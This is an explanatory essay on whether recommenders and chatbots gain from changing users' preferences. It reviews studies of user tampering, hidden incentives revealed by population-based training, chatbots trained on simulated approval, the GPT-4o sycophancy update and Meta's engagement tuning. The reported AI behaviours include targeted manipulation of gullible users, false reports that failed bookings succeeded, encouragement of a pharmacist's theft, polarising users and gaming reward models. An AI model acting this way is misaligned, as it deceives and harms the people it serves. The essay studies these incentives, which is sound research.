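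One of their constructed games contains all three. At the start, the system commits either to leaving the user alone, which earns 1 point a step, or to influencing her. Influencing her loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, and her preferences change only after the second. The third step earns 9 points, and each later step earns one point less than the step before.

| Steps counted | Leave her alone | Influence her | What is optimal |
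|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −10 | Leave her alone (no time to change her) |
| 2 | 2 | −20 | Leave her alone |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | Leave her alone |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | Influence her |
| 15 | 15 | 19 | Influence her |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | Leave her alone |

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. A system trained with a horizon shorter than N steps cannot learn to bring about a change that takes N steps. In the game, this rules out influence at a horizon of one. The same limit applies to good influence, such as teaching someone a difficult idea.

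A longer horizon also gives the system time to make up for what it loses by influencing the user. With a horizon of two steps, the system could already change the user, but the early losses outweigh the later gains until the horizon reaches six steps. Bob's case and every case that Theorem 1 covers are of this kind.

Third, a longer horizon can instead discourage influence, by including its later losses. Over sixteen or more steps, the falling rewards mean that influence again lowers the total reward, and only a system that counts that far will avoid it. Carroll and colleagues give clickbait as an everyday example. A misleading headline gets more clicks today than an honest one, but it disillusions users with the site, and they click less afterwards. A recommender that counts one step and starts afresh each time will serve clickbait to every user who still trusts it. One that counts two or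 more steps ahead will serve news, though if it has a fixed stopping point, it will still serve clickbait at the last step, when there are no later clicks to lose. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons, and its tests succeeded.

Lengthening a recommender's horizon until clickbait no longer increases its reward might let it learn to addict users. Building up an addictive habit takes many steps, so a recommender with a short horizon can't discover how to do it. Carroll and colleagues offer this as a hypothetical, and say it remains an open question whether real recommenders trained by reinforcement learning find harmful long-term strategies. Either way, no single horizon is safe against every kind of influence, because each kind becomes possible, starts to increase reward and stops increasing it at its own set of horizon lengths.

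It can be hard to tell how far into the future a system is optimizing. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video on its own, which looks myopic, but it chose the one with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show what can happen when developers keep retraining such a system. The predictor learns how much people watch after each recommendation under the current version. The next version recommends whatever has the highest prediction, which changes what people see afterwards, and the predictor is then retrained on the new data. This is a standard way of solving a reinforcement learning problem, and if the predictions are accurate enough, it converges on the best long-term policy.

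In the political-videos example, retraining never found its optimum because each round fitted only the user's immediate enjoyment. Here, the number the system predicts includes the later effects of a recommendation. Carroll and colleagues conclude that such a system's real horizon is the longest horizon of any of its metrics, though they add that in practice predictions are noisy, users' circumstances change, and platforms filter and reorder the results.

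Even a system that plans only one step ahead can gain by changing its user if the user scores the step at its end. Suppose Bob scored the first step only after the content had changed him. Showing him the content would earn 100 in that step and doing nothing would earn 10, so the system would show it. Assistants that learn from people's ratings of finished answers are in a similar position.

### The case against short-sighted training

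There is another objection to keeping systems myopic. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), a group at Google, argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that short-sighted training is a source of long-term harm. Developers tune assistants on ratings and comparisons of single responses, so what people like in the moment stands in for what is good for them. An assistant that flatters someone after a quarrel gets a good rating, though she may become worse at seeing her own part in quarrels. One that finishes her work instantly also gets a good rating, though she may not learn to do it herself. The researchers want alignment methods to account for effects over months and years.

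Denton and colleagues base their evidence on a review of other people's studies, including a year-long one in which cancer specialists who used AI became more productive at first and then gradually lost expertise. The review is evidence that long use can harm people, but much weaker evidence that the training horizon causes the harm, because it includes no comparison between assistants trained on short-term and long-term feedback. Denton and colleagues also say that alignment methods are not the only cause.

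The two camps disagree less than it seems, because they are worried about different things. An assistant trained on immediate ratings gains nothing when its user's skills decline. The decline is a side effect that continues because the ratings don't measure it. Myopia protects people from a system that gains by changing them, but not from damage that nobody is measuring.

A longer horizon fixes this only if the damage eventually lowers the score. Clickbait eventually lowers it because users who have lost trust click less, but a loss of skills may raise it. Someone who can no longer write a letter without the assistant will come back more often, so a system that maximised use over the next year would gain from her dependence. Denton and colleagues see the same danger in the history of recommenders. Platforms moved from counting clicks to pursuing "long-term value", but mostly measured it by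 whether users stayed and kept engaging, and this often failed to reduce harms such as addiction, or made them worse.

They would therefore have developers optimise for well-being over a long horizon. But if well-being is measured by the person's own report, Theorem 1 applies to it as much as to clicks. If it is easier to lower Alice's expectations of her health than to improve her health, a system that looks far enough ahead does best by lowering them. A measure that didn't depend on her cognitive state would avoid this, but then someone else would have to decide what is good for her. Denton and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism and say that developers must make explicit whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and by which values, but they don't offer a way to choose.

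### User tampering

Theorem 1 gives a condition on scores, while Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, examine the chain of causes by which a recommender could gain from changing a user. They call it user tampering when a recommender changes a user's opinions or tastes because this raises its later reward. They analyse it with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and different shapes mark the system's decisions, its rewards and everything else.

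At each step x, a typical recommender works from a record of the user's recent behaviour, S_x, such as her clicks on each category of article over the last hour and the last day. It makes a recommendation, A_x. Her response goes into the next record, S_{x+1}, and the system receives a reward, R_x, if she clicked. The chain is

A_x → S_{x+1} → R_x

and it is the one designers intend: recommend something she will like, and get a click.

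But the record leaves something out. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about politics at their university. One of them cares about politics. The other clicked because his friends were in the photographs. Their records are identical, yet they will respond differently to an article about national politics. So the diagram needs another variable, the user's actual opinions and interests, which the system never observes. The researchers call it θᵀ. It affects what she clicks on, and what she has read can affect it. That adds a second chain:

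A_x → θᵀ_{x+1} → S_{x+2} → R_{x+1}

Today's recommendation changes a user's opinions, which affects how she responds to tomorrow's recommendation and so raises or lowers tomorrow's reward. The effect can also continue through her opinions over many steps.

Kasirzadeh and Evans classify user tampering as a form of transition tampering. It can look like reward function tampering, because the user's response decides whether a recommendation is rewarded. But in reward function tampering, the system gets a higher score by altering its own version of the intended scoring rule, as if a cleaning robot edited the file that defines "clean". A recommender that changes its user leaves the rule alone, and a click earns one point both before and after the change. The user becomes more or less likely to click, which is a change in the recommender's environment. In an MDP, the transition rule T describes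 how the environment behaves, so the change belongs there.

The classification matters because most of the remedies researchers had already proposed for reward function tampering don't work for recommenders. Those remedies require that the hidden quantity the system might tamper with has no effect on what the system observes next. In recommendation, the hidden quantity is the user's opinions, and the system can learn from her clicks only because her opinions affect them.

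Carroll and colleagues instead treat a change in preferences as a change in the reward function. In a DR-MDP, Bob's score for the same content goes from −100 to 100. A model can also describe the same events by including a person's cognitive state in the environment and using one reward function for everything, but Carroll and colleagues see a risk in this. The most natural way to read such a model is that each moment should be scored by the preferences the person has at that moment, which is the objective under which the system turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist. A designer who adopts this reading has made a contestable choice without noticing it.

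The second chain in the diagram only makes tampering possible. Kasirzadeh and Evans assume the arrow from recommendations to opinions, reasoning that what people read can change their interests, but the diagram doesn't show the effect's strength or direction. A system gains from tampering only if it can move the user's opinions and some way of moving them raises its expected reward. When both conditions hold, the researchers call user tampering learnable. A system may still never learn it, for example because its training ends before it comes across the strategy.

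They use a separate term, exploiting user tampering, for a system that has learned to tamper. They compare the policy the system learned, π, with the policy π′ that the same training would produce if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. The system exploits user tampering if π and π′ recommend different things in at least one situation.

If conspiracy content couldn't change Bob, showing it to him would earn −100 every time, and a well-trained system would never do it. So a system that shows it to natural Bob to collect the later rewards is exploiting user tampering. The one-step clickbait recommender isn't, because it would choose the misleading headline whether or not the headline cost it the user's trust. It still has an influence incentive by Carroll and colleagues' definition, because every optimal policy for its objective changes the user. Their definition compares the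 user with how she would have been if the system had done nothing, while the test for exploitation compares the system with how it would have been if people couldn't change.

Running that comparison directly requires a population whose preferences recommendations cannot change, and no platform has one. Researchers can simulate one, and Kasirzadeh and Evans reported that a recommender exploited its users in a simulation.

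## Do trained systems act on that incentive?

A system could gain by changing its users and still never learn to do so. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) therefore distinguishes incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is present if the behaviour would raise the system's score. A training method reveals it if a system with enough capacity and experience would learn the behaviour more often than by chance. The system pursues it if it behaves that way. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden.

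A recommender trained only on immediate clicks might improve its later accuracy by driving away hard-to-predict users, but its training never connects that improvement to the actions that caused it. Developers may rely on this without realising it. Krueger and colleagues asked whether a routine change to the training method could reveal the incentive without any change to the objective.

### Two small tests

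The experiments date from 2020 and use tiny systems, which makes it easy to see what the training did. In one test, a system repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Both average zero, so predicting zero gives the lowest expected squared error at each step. But if the system predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number stops varying at the next step. A worse prediction now therefore reduces later error, much as overestimating the user's enjoyment did in the political-videos example.

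In the other test, a system plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. It either defects or cooperates, and its reward depends on this move and the last one:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Whatever the previous move was, defecting earns half a point more than cooperating on the current step, but cooperating adds a full point to the next reward. A system that always defects gets −0.5 a step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The systems were trained to count only the present reward, so they should defect. One that mostly cooperates fails the test, because it is acting on an incentive that was supposed to stay hidden.

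Systems trained in the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which developers train many copies of a system at once. At regular intervals, they replace the worst fifth of the copies with duplicates of the best fifth and randomly adjust training settings such as the learning rate. Each copy still learned only from its immediate score. But with large populations, the systems often failed both tests, and more frequent selection made failure more common. A copy that happens to have been cooperating is already earning higher rewards when the copies are compared, so selection keeps it.

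Failures occurred even with selection after every step, which compares copies over a horizon no longer than the one they are trained on. The researchers think this happens because a copy cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago too, so cooperation and high rewards tend to occur together. They found the same effect without selection. Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, ended up cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even though it was set to ignore the future completely. Setting the optimisation horizon to one step may therefore not produce a myopic system.

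Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each copy to a different environment after every step. A copy that cooperates then leaves the benefit to whichever copy arrives next, and gains no advantage in the comparison. This brought both tests back to nearly the level of ordinary training. (With ten copies and selection after every step, up to 20% of moves were still cooperative.)

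It did not work well in their third experiment, a simulated news site. Showing a topic to one type of user always raised that type's interest in it, and users visited more or less often depending on how much they liked the top article. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests also drifted sooner and further, and the mix of users changed faster. Among equally accurate systems, population-based training caused more drift than ordinary training only above 60% accuracy. Below that, it caused less, perhaps because only fairly good predictors could pick up the incentive.

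The drift was built into the simulated users, so the experiment measures only how much the selection step added. But companies do something similar when they train a product on immediate feedback and then use trials to decide which version to keep. In the political-videos example, a company running such a trial would have kept the prediction that pushed the user's taste further.

### A recommender that polarised its users

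Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender that was meant to look ahead. It made 30 recommendations to each of five simulated users, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and it earned a point for every click. The strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. The moderate left-wing user began at 30% for left-wing articles, 25% for centrist ones and 10% for right-wing ones. Two right-wing users mirrored these, and a centrist user began at 40% for centrist articles and 20% for each of the other kinds.

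Whenever a left-wing user saw a right-wing article, the simulation multiplied her chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averaged more than 1, capping the chance at 75%. Right-wing users reacted to left-wing articles in the same way, and centrist users' chances of clicking did not change.

The researchers ran the trained recommender 10,000 times with each user. For roughly the first quarter of the recommendations, it showed a left-wing user mostly left-wing and centrist articles, and her clicks indicated what kind of user she was. In the second quarter it showed her mostly right-wing articles, which she rarely clicked. Then it went back to left-wing articles, which she was now more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It also followed the same phases with four users who had not appeared in training.

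Polarising the strongly left-wing user first can get the recommender more clicks. Showing her only left-wing articles would get 12 on average. If polarising her raised her click probability to the ceiling, the last 15 articles alone would get about 11, so even a few clicks from the first 15 would put the recommender ahead. The centrist, whose preferences could not change, serves as a rough control, and the recommender gave him what he already liked.

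Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a simpler policy, which recommended ten articles at random and then stuck with whichever source had earned the most clicks per article. It did about as well as the trained recommender. They find this worrying, because repeated retraining kept leading to the polarising policy when a less polarising one was nearly as good. The simple policy would still polarise users somewhat, since about three of its ten random articles would come from the opposing side. The comparison also suggests that the recommender gained little by polarising people, so in a noisier setting it might never have learned to.

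The researchers programmed the simulated users with a heavily simplified rule, based on studies in which people who saw many opposing posts became more polarised. They chose a simple form of Q-learning because it is guaranteed to find the best policy with enough training. The result confirms that the best policy for this objective is to tamper with users who respond this way. It does not show whether real users respond this way, or whether a large commercial system would discover that policy.

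### Training a chatbot on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used language models to play the users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot that its developer had already trained to behave safely. It is small and old by 2026 standards. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users for one or two turns, and another language model, prompted to take the user's point of view, rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth a thumbs-down. They fine-tuned the chatbot on these conversations and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

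| Setting | What the simulated users rated highly | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit they wanted to continue | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | Hearing that a booking had worked, when it had failed | Report success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | The conversation after they had tried something risky | Leave out the dangers, so that more users tried it |
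| Politics | Agreement | Agree with even the most extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings and got worse with training. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a gambling habit, asked for reassurance about taking medicine from work to sell. The trained chatbot called it a temporary loan and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice.

Not every therapy user would realistically reward this, so the researchers made most of them give sensible ratings. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and give everyone else appropriate advice. It told the two groups apart by a short profile that described each user as gullible or independent. When the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, the chatbot learned to tell the groups apart even faster.

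In another version, half the users rewarded harmful behavior and half didn't. All of them opened with the same message, so the chatbot could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded this and in 20% of conversations with those who didn't.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix in standard safety-training data, which barely reduced the harmful behaviour even when it made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on public tests for flattery and toxicity, which could mislead a developer into thinking the problem had gone away. These tests were poor at detecting the behaviour anyway, since the chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored the same as before training.

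The other remedy was to have a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harmful behaviour, but none of the four versions tested was clearly the best. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from reporting false successes, but the chatbot then learned to discourage people from booking at all, for instance by casting doubt on the trip. The filter let these conversations through even though it could see every failed booking and its instructions classed hiding errors from the user as deception. The same training produced harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

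These results show less about preference change than they may seem to. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" rather than "tampering" because the chatbot mostly exploited dispositions that users already had. The pharmacist, for example, arrived wanting permission. The advice setting is closest to Bob's case, since users were undecided and the chatbot gained later by first getting them to try something. But the researchers made the risky choice pleasant in that setting, which they admit is unrealistic. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, long enough for slower kinds of influence, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much.

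### What simulated users are good for

Researchers can do things to simulated users that they could never do to people, such as freezing their preferences, rerunning the same conversation with one detail changed, or encouraging thousands of addicts to relapse. This makes simulated users good for testing whether ordinary training methods will learn to exploit a certain kind of user when exploitation is possible. In all three studies, at least one method did. Such a result also disproves general reassurances, for example that a safety-trained model will stay safe when developers optimise it for approval.

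Simulated users are much less useful for finding out how people behave. Their creators decide how easily they change, either with an explicit rule or with a prompt, and a language model playing a user may itself be susceptible to flattery. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) cites a growing body of work suggesting that training on simulated users is promising, but a simulation good enough to improve a product could still be wrong about the small minority of users who matter here. Williams and colleagues reply that their argument requires only that a few susceptible people exist. That is plausible, but it doesn't tell us how many there are, how strongly they respond or whether the changes last.

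Some evidence comes from people. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human evaluators, who then gave wrong feedback on factual and coding questions. The evaluators were paid, and the model had no information about them individually, whereas someone who uses a chatbot for months reveals much more about themselves.

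### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT for most of its 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April the company had noticed the problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it started restoring the previous version.

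OpenAI first blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 2 May it published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The developers had added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

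The launch process did not stop it either. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, and users in small trials seemed to like the new version. The company released it on the basis of those trials and later called that the wrong decision. Users' approval therefore pushed the model towards flattery both in training and in the decision to release it, much as selection did in the population-based experiments.

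In this case, a widely used system learned to please people in ways that were bad for them, but it is incomplete evidence about the incentive to change people. OpenAI published no measurements and altered several things at once, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed. The update was also live for only a few days, and the company did not report whether users' preferences changed. OpenAI planned to fix the problem by giving more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would discourage flattery that people come to regret but, like any longer horizon, could also reward changing what satisfies them.

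### Real users at Meta

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would get a heart reaction from users. They then used its predictions as one of three rewards for a larger Llama 3 chatbot, alongside helpfulness and safety. With a small weight on hearts, the rate of heart reactions rose by 9.7% in a live trial, and helpfulness scores fell by 4%. With three times that weight, the rate rose by 28%, from about 0.1% of messages to 0.128%, and helpfulness scores fell by 16%.

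The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and it also said goodbye more often. People often leave a heart when they are saying goodbye, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most heavily trained version, which sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't finished. This behavior exploits a pattern in when people leave hearts and doesn't change their preferences. The largest gains in hearts came in emotional uses such as role-play, relationship support and companionship.

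Real feedback is also far sparser than simulated feedback. Williams and colleagues had a rating for every conversation, while only one Meta AI message in a thousand gets a heart. Han and colleagues still collected 100,000 hearts. If 2% of users were easy to exploit and left hearts as often as everyone else, about 2,000 of those hearts would come from them. The researchers did not report whether that is enough for a chatbot to learn to treat these people differently.

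*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer effort by Meta to optimise the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger for engagement. Between July 2024 and April 2025, Meta deployed eight successive versions and compared each with its predecessor in a seven-day trial. Seven of them increased engagement, with gains of up to 19.4% in use per active user. Across all 15 versions, including those developed before launch, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share that lectured users fell from about 25% to under 18%.

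The training adjusted one reply at a time, and its main reward came from trained annotators rather than users. But the trials compared versions by a week of user behaviour, and Krueger and colleagues' tests revealed hidden incentives when short-sighted training was combined with longer-term selection in this way. The selection pressure was much weaker here, with eight versions rather than many rounds of selection among many copies, and a week leaves little time to change anyone. We can't tell from the engagement figures whether the character changed its users, because one that writes better replies and one that makes its users more dependent would both do well.

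One version was trained so hard to produce what a reward model predicted users would like that, on real users' conversations, the reward model scored it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time. Actual use per active user fell by 2.9%. The company now aims to keep a new version's win rate on the reward model below 65%. A system trained on predicted approval can often raise its score more easily by exploiting errors in the prediction than by changing what users want, which gives people some accidental protection for as long as the predictions are poor.

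### How much do people reward flattery?

All of this assumes that people's feedback favours agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using three large collections of human judgements. An automated grader that separates warranted agreement from flattery assessed whether the answer people preferred in each pair was the more agreeable one. In data from paid crowdworkers, the preferred answer was more agreeable 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points among users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and only 1.5 points in a dataset from annotators in five countries. In all three datasets, the two answers were most often tied on agreeableness, and the preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right.

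Preferences varied a lot around these averages. When users made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the five-country annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. So the simulated users who always reward encouragement are an exaggeration, but feedback from some real groups does favour agreeable answers on moral and personal matters, where flattery can do harm.

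Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 existing models without further training. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate of unwarranted agreement by about 7 percentage points. Williams and colleagues' chatbot had used such profiles to pick out the people it could exploit, but here an earlier conversation with a different person also raised the rate, so the increase did not require information about the user. A long analytical text slightly lowered the rate.

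## Do recommenders and assistants change what people want?

Meta's most heavily trained chatbot received more hearts, but that is not evidence that its users' preferences changed. Researchers who study this question in people need to establish up to three things. First, preferences changed if people want something different at the end of a study than they did at the start. Second, the system caused the change if similar people who used a different system, or none, changed less. Third, the training rewards the change if the system scores higher because people have changed. A system is doing to people what Kasirzadeh and Evans' recommender did to its simulated users only if all three hold.

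Surveys taken before and after people use a recommender or assistant can show that their preferences changed. Showing that the system caused the change takes a comparison group, preferably one that researchers chose at random. Showing that training rewards the change requires knowing the system's objective and how people whose preferences changed score on it, and companies rarely publish either.

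### How much do people's answers vary anyway?

Even showing that preferences have changed is hard, because people don't always give the same answer twice. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants made 60 choices per session, and six of the comparisons came up twice in every session. The researchers analysed the 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions, over up to two weeks. No AI system advised the participants, and nobody tried to change their minds.

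On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and did so more often when it involved more trade-offs. Rates like these are compatible with no change in preferences. Someone who gives her usual answer nine times in ten, and slips at random otherwise, will contradict herself on 18% of pairs of occasions (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

Some of the variation did have a pattern. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session, and found that models from sessions further apart were slightly less similar. About a third of participants were consistent in both their answers and their fitted models. Over time, these people relied more heavily on the feature they cared about most. They may have been simplifying their decisions because they were tired, or they may have been working out what mattered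 to them. A designer would want to ignore a change caused by tiredness and respect one that came from reflection, but both produce the same choices. The researchers conclude that choices alone can't distinguish the two explanations, and suggest also asking people for their reasons.

A value learner that watches Alice order fast food has the same problem, which also makes its predictions less accurate. Models trained on the choices of the least steady participants were wrong about 16 percentage points more often than models of the steadiest, and in three of four tests their errors grew over time.

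Randomly assigning users to two groups can help show whether a system changes preferences. Noise and natural preference change affect both groups about equally, so if one group's preferences shift more, the difference in treatment probably caused it, even if nobody can tell which individuals changed. This doesn't work for a single user, because nobody can observe how that user's preferences would have developed without the assistant.

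### From television ratings to political feeds

In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues reported three early laboratory experiments on anchoring by recommenders. Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they have just seen. In two of the experiments, participants rated television programmes immediately after watching them, and their ratings shifted towards those a recommender had supposedly predicted.

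Perhaps the prediction made people enjoy the programme more, or perhaps they only relied on it when choosing a rating. A rating taken straight after viewing can't distinguish between these explanations, and it doesn't show what people would want to watch a week later. Either effect is a problem for a recommender that learns from ratings, because some of its data reflect its own predictions.

Later experiments altered the feeds of live platforms. In a study conducted with Meta during the 2020 US election, researchers turned off Facebook's ranking algorithm for some users. Andrea Costa reports in an article for Bocconi University that this had no measurable effect on their political attitudes, which might suggest that feeds don't change what people think.

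*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that conclusion. In 2023 the researchers ran their own experiment on X, formerly Twitter, with 4,965 active users in the United States, according to Nature Asia. They randomly assigned each participant to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Some participants had already been using the algorithmic feed and others had not, so the researchers could study both switching it on and switching it off.

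*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* reports that switching to the algorithmic feed made users 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. It also made them 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The algorithm showed more posts from conservatives and activists and fewer from traditional news outlets. Nature Asia reports that switching the algorithm off had little effect on people's views or on the accounts they followed.

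According to the University of St.Gallen's summary, the researchers explain this asymmetry by saying that the algorithm led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following after it was gone. Their feeds therefore still included posts from accounts the algorithm had helped them choose.

An experiment that only switches an algorithm off is a weak test of whether it ever influenced anyone. The participants had already used the algorithm for a long time, so the experiment compares people still using it with people who may still be affected by it. Carroll and colleagues define influence relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Estimating that requires people the system hasn't yet acted on, who are scarce on a platform where most people use the algorithm.

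The X experiment also has weaknesses. People who had been using a chronological feed may differ from those who hadn't, which may explain some of the asymmetry. The study lasted only seven weeks, and the evidence that its effects persist is indirect because it comes from people who already used the algorithm and whose views did not move back. The experiment shifted opinions on current issues but not which party people said they identified with.

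If people's political answers are even half as unsteady as the answers about kidneys, a five-point shift is almost impossible to see in one person's record, and detecting it takes thousands of people. A platform could therefore change its users' opinions without any user or engineer being able to identify someone whose opinion it had changed.

X's algorithm also increased engagement, but the increase may not have come from changing people's opinions. Conservative activists' posts may draw more reactions from everyone, which would make the change of opinion a side effect. To find out, researchers would have to show the same feed to people whose opinions had moved and people whose opinions hadn't, and see who engaged more.

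### A shift in values that lasted minutes

An assistant can affect people through conversation as well as through what it selects. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether a conversation changes people's values even when the assistant tries not to take sides. They gave 200 US adults three real dilemmas that people had posted online, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner likes where they live. For each dilemma, participants wrote advice and then filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

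The conditions differed only for the second dilemma. Three groups of 50 discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. The models had instructions to help people think without recommending an action or promoting any value. The fourth group read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations and couldn't reply. This comparison separates the effect of conversation from that of reading AI text.

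After the conversations, participants gave more weight to personal interests, such as achievement and independence, relative to social ones, such as security and concern for others. The gap between the conversation groups and the reading group was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. The effect size d, which is this gap divided by the typical spread of people's scores, ranged from 0.37 to 0.51. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Most of the shift came from a higher rating for ambition and success, and people did not report caring noticeably less about others.

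By the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had shrunk to almost nothing (between −0.06 and +0.08 points). A typical session lasted under half an hour, so the effect faded within minutes. Rahman and colleagues compare it to the way recently activated ideas influence the next judgement and then fade. The last dilemma was also on a new subject, which may have contributed to the fading. The conversation groups spent about four minutes longer on the second dilemma than the readers did, so the design can't separate the effect of talking from the effect of extra time.

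Even a temporary shift can matter if someone makes a decision during it. People who ask an assistant about a job offer, for example, may well reply to the employer that afternoon. The participants wrote their advice straight after talking to the model, and it contained more words and ideas from their own conversation than from another person's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma.

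Participants' opinions of the models did not predict who had been influenced. The 150 people who had conversations gave the model seven ratings, including quality, likeability, intelligence and trustworthiness. Together, these ratings explained 7.5% of the differences in how far people moved, which could be due to chance. A sample of that size could have missed a modest link, but a company that relied on user satisfaction to find out whether its assistant was shifting people's values would have learned very little. The result also bears on whether people's later consent to being changed can be trusted.

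The shift is best read as a side effect, since nothing in the experiment rewarded the models for it. It occurred with all three models, in nearly the same direction.

### Whom people would rather talk to

The studies most directly relevant to training concern whether people would rather take their troubles to an AI or to a person. A company that earns money from use has a financial interest in people preferring the AI.

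Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, ran three studies with 1,951 participants. People recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether they preferred to share it with an AI or a human stranger. In two of the studies, the researchers then randomly assigned people, regardless of their choice, to a five-minute text conversation with a stranger or an AI (GPT-4o in one study, Claude Opus 4.6 in the other). Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI in future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

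Most of this gap of nearly 25 points came from the people who talked to a human. Judging by the group sizes, about 68% of the AI group had chosen an AI before the conversation, so their preference for AI rose by only about two points. In the group that talked to a person, the share preferring AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. Five minutes with a stranger apparently changed people's preferences more than five minutes with a chatbot, though the wording of the question also changed slightly.

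The conversations also changed people's beliefs. Participants who talked to an AI thought afterwards that it could give much more emotional support than they had expected (d = 0.91). Among those who had wanted a human, belief in the AI's support rose to the level at which those who had wanted an AI started. Participants who talked to a person found people much less judgemental than they had feared (d = 1.02). This resembles Russell's durian example more than a change of taste, since the conversations may have informed people without altering what they wanted from a listener.

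In a fourth study, the researchers worked with OpenAI and followed 981 people for 28 days. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Some were given personal topics, some were given non-personal topics, and some could talk about anything. At the start and end, the researchers asked participants whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with an AI, and whether they would choose to with a human. Participants could say yes to both.

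| Conversation topics | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

A month of personal conversations raised willingness to confide in an AI by about 13 points and lowered willingness to confide in a human by about 9, compared with the non-personal group. People in the open-ended group, whose situation was closest to ordinary use, moved towards AI nearly as far. Their willingness to confide in a human fell less, and the difference from the non-personal group could be due to chance.

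All three groups used ChatGPT, so the study is evidence about the effect of having personal conversations with it, not of using it at all. The groups also began further apart than random assignment would usually leave them, at 31.6% against 20.2%. The researchers adjusted for this, but the result would be more convincing if the starting points had matched. They also analysed fewer than 40% of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and people who were comfortable confiding in a chatbot may have been more likely to finish a month of doing so.

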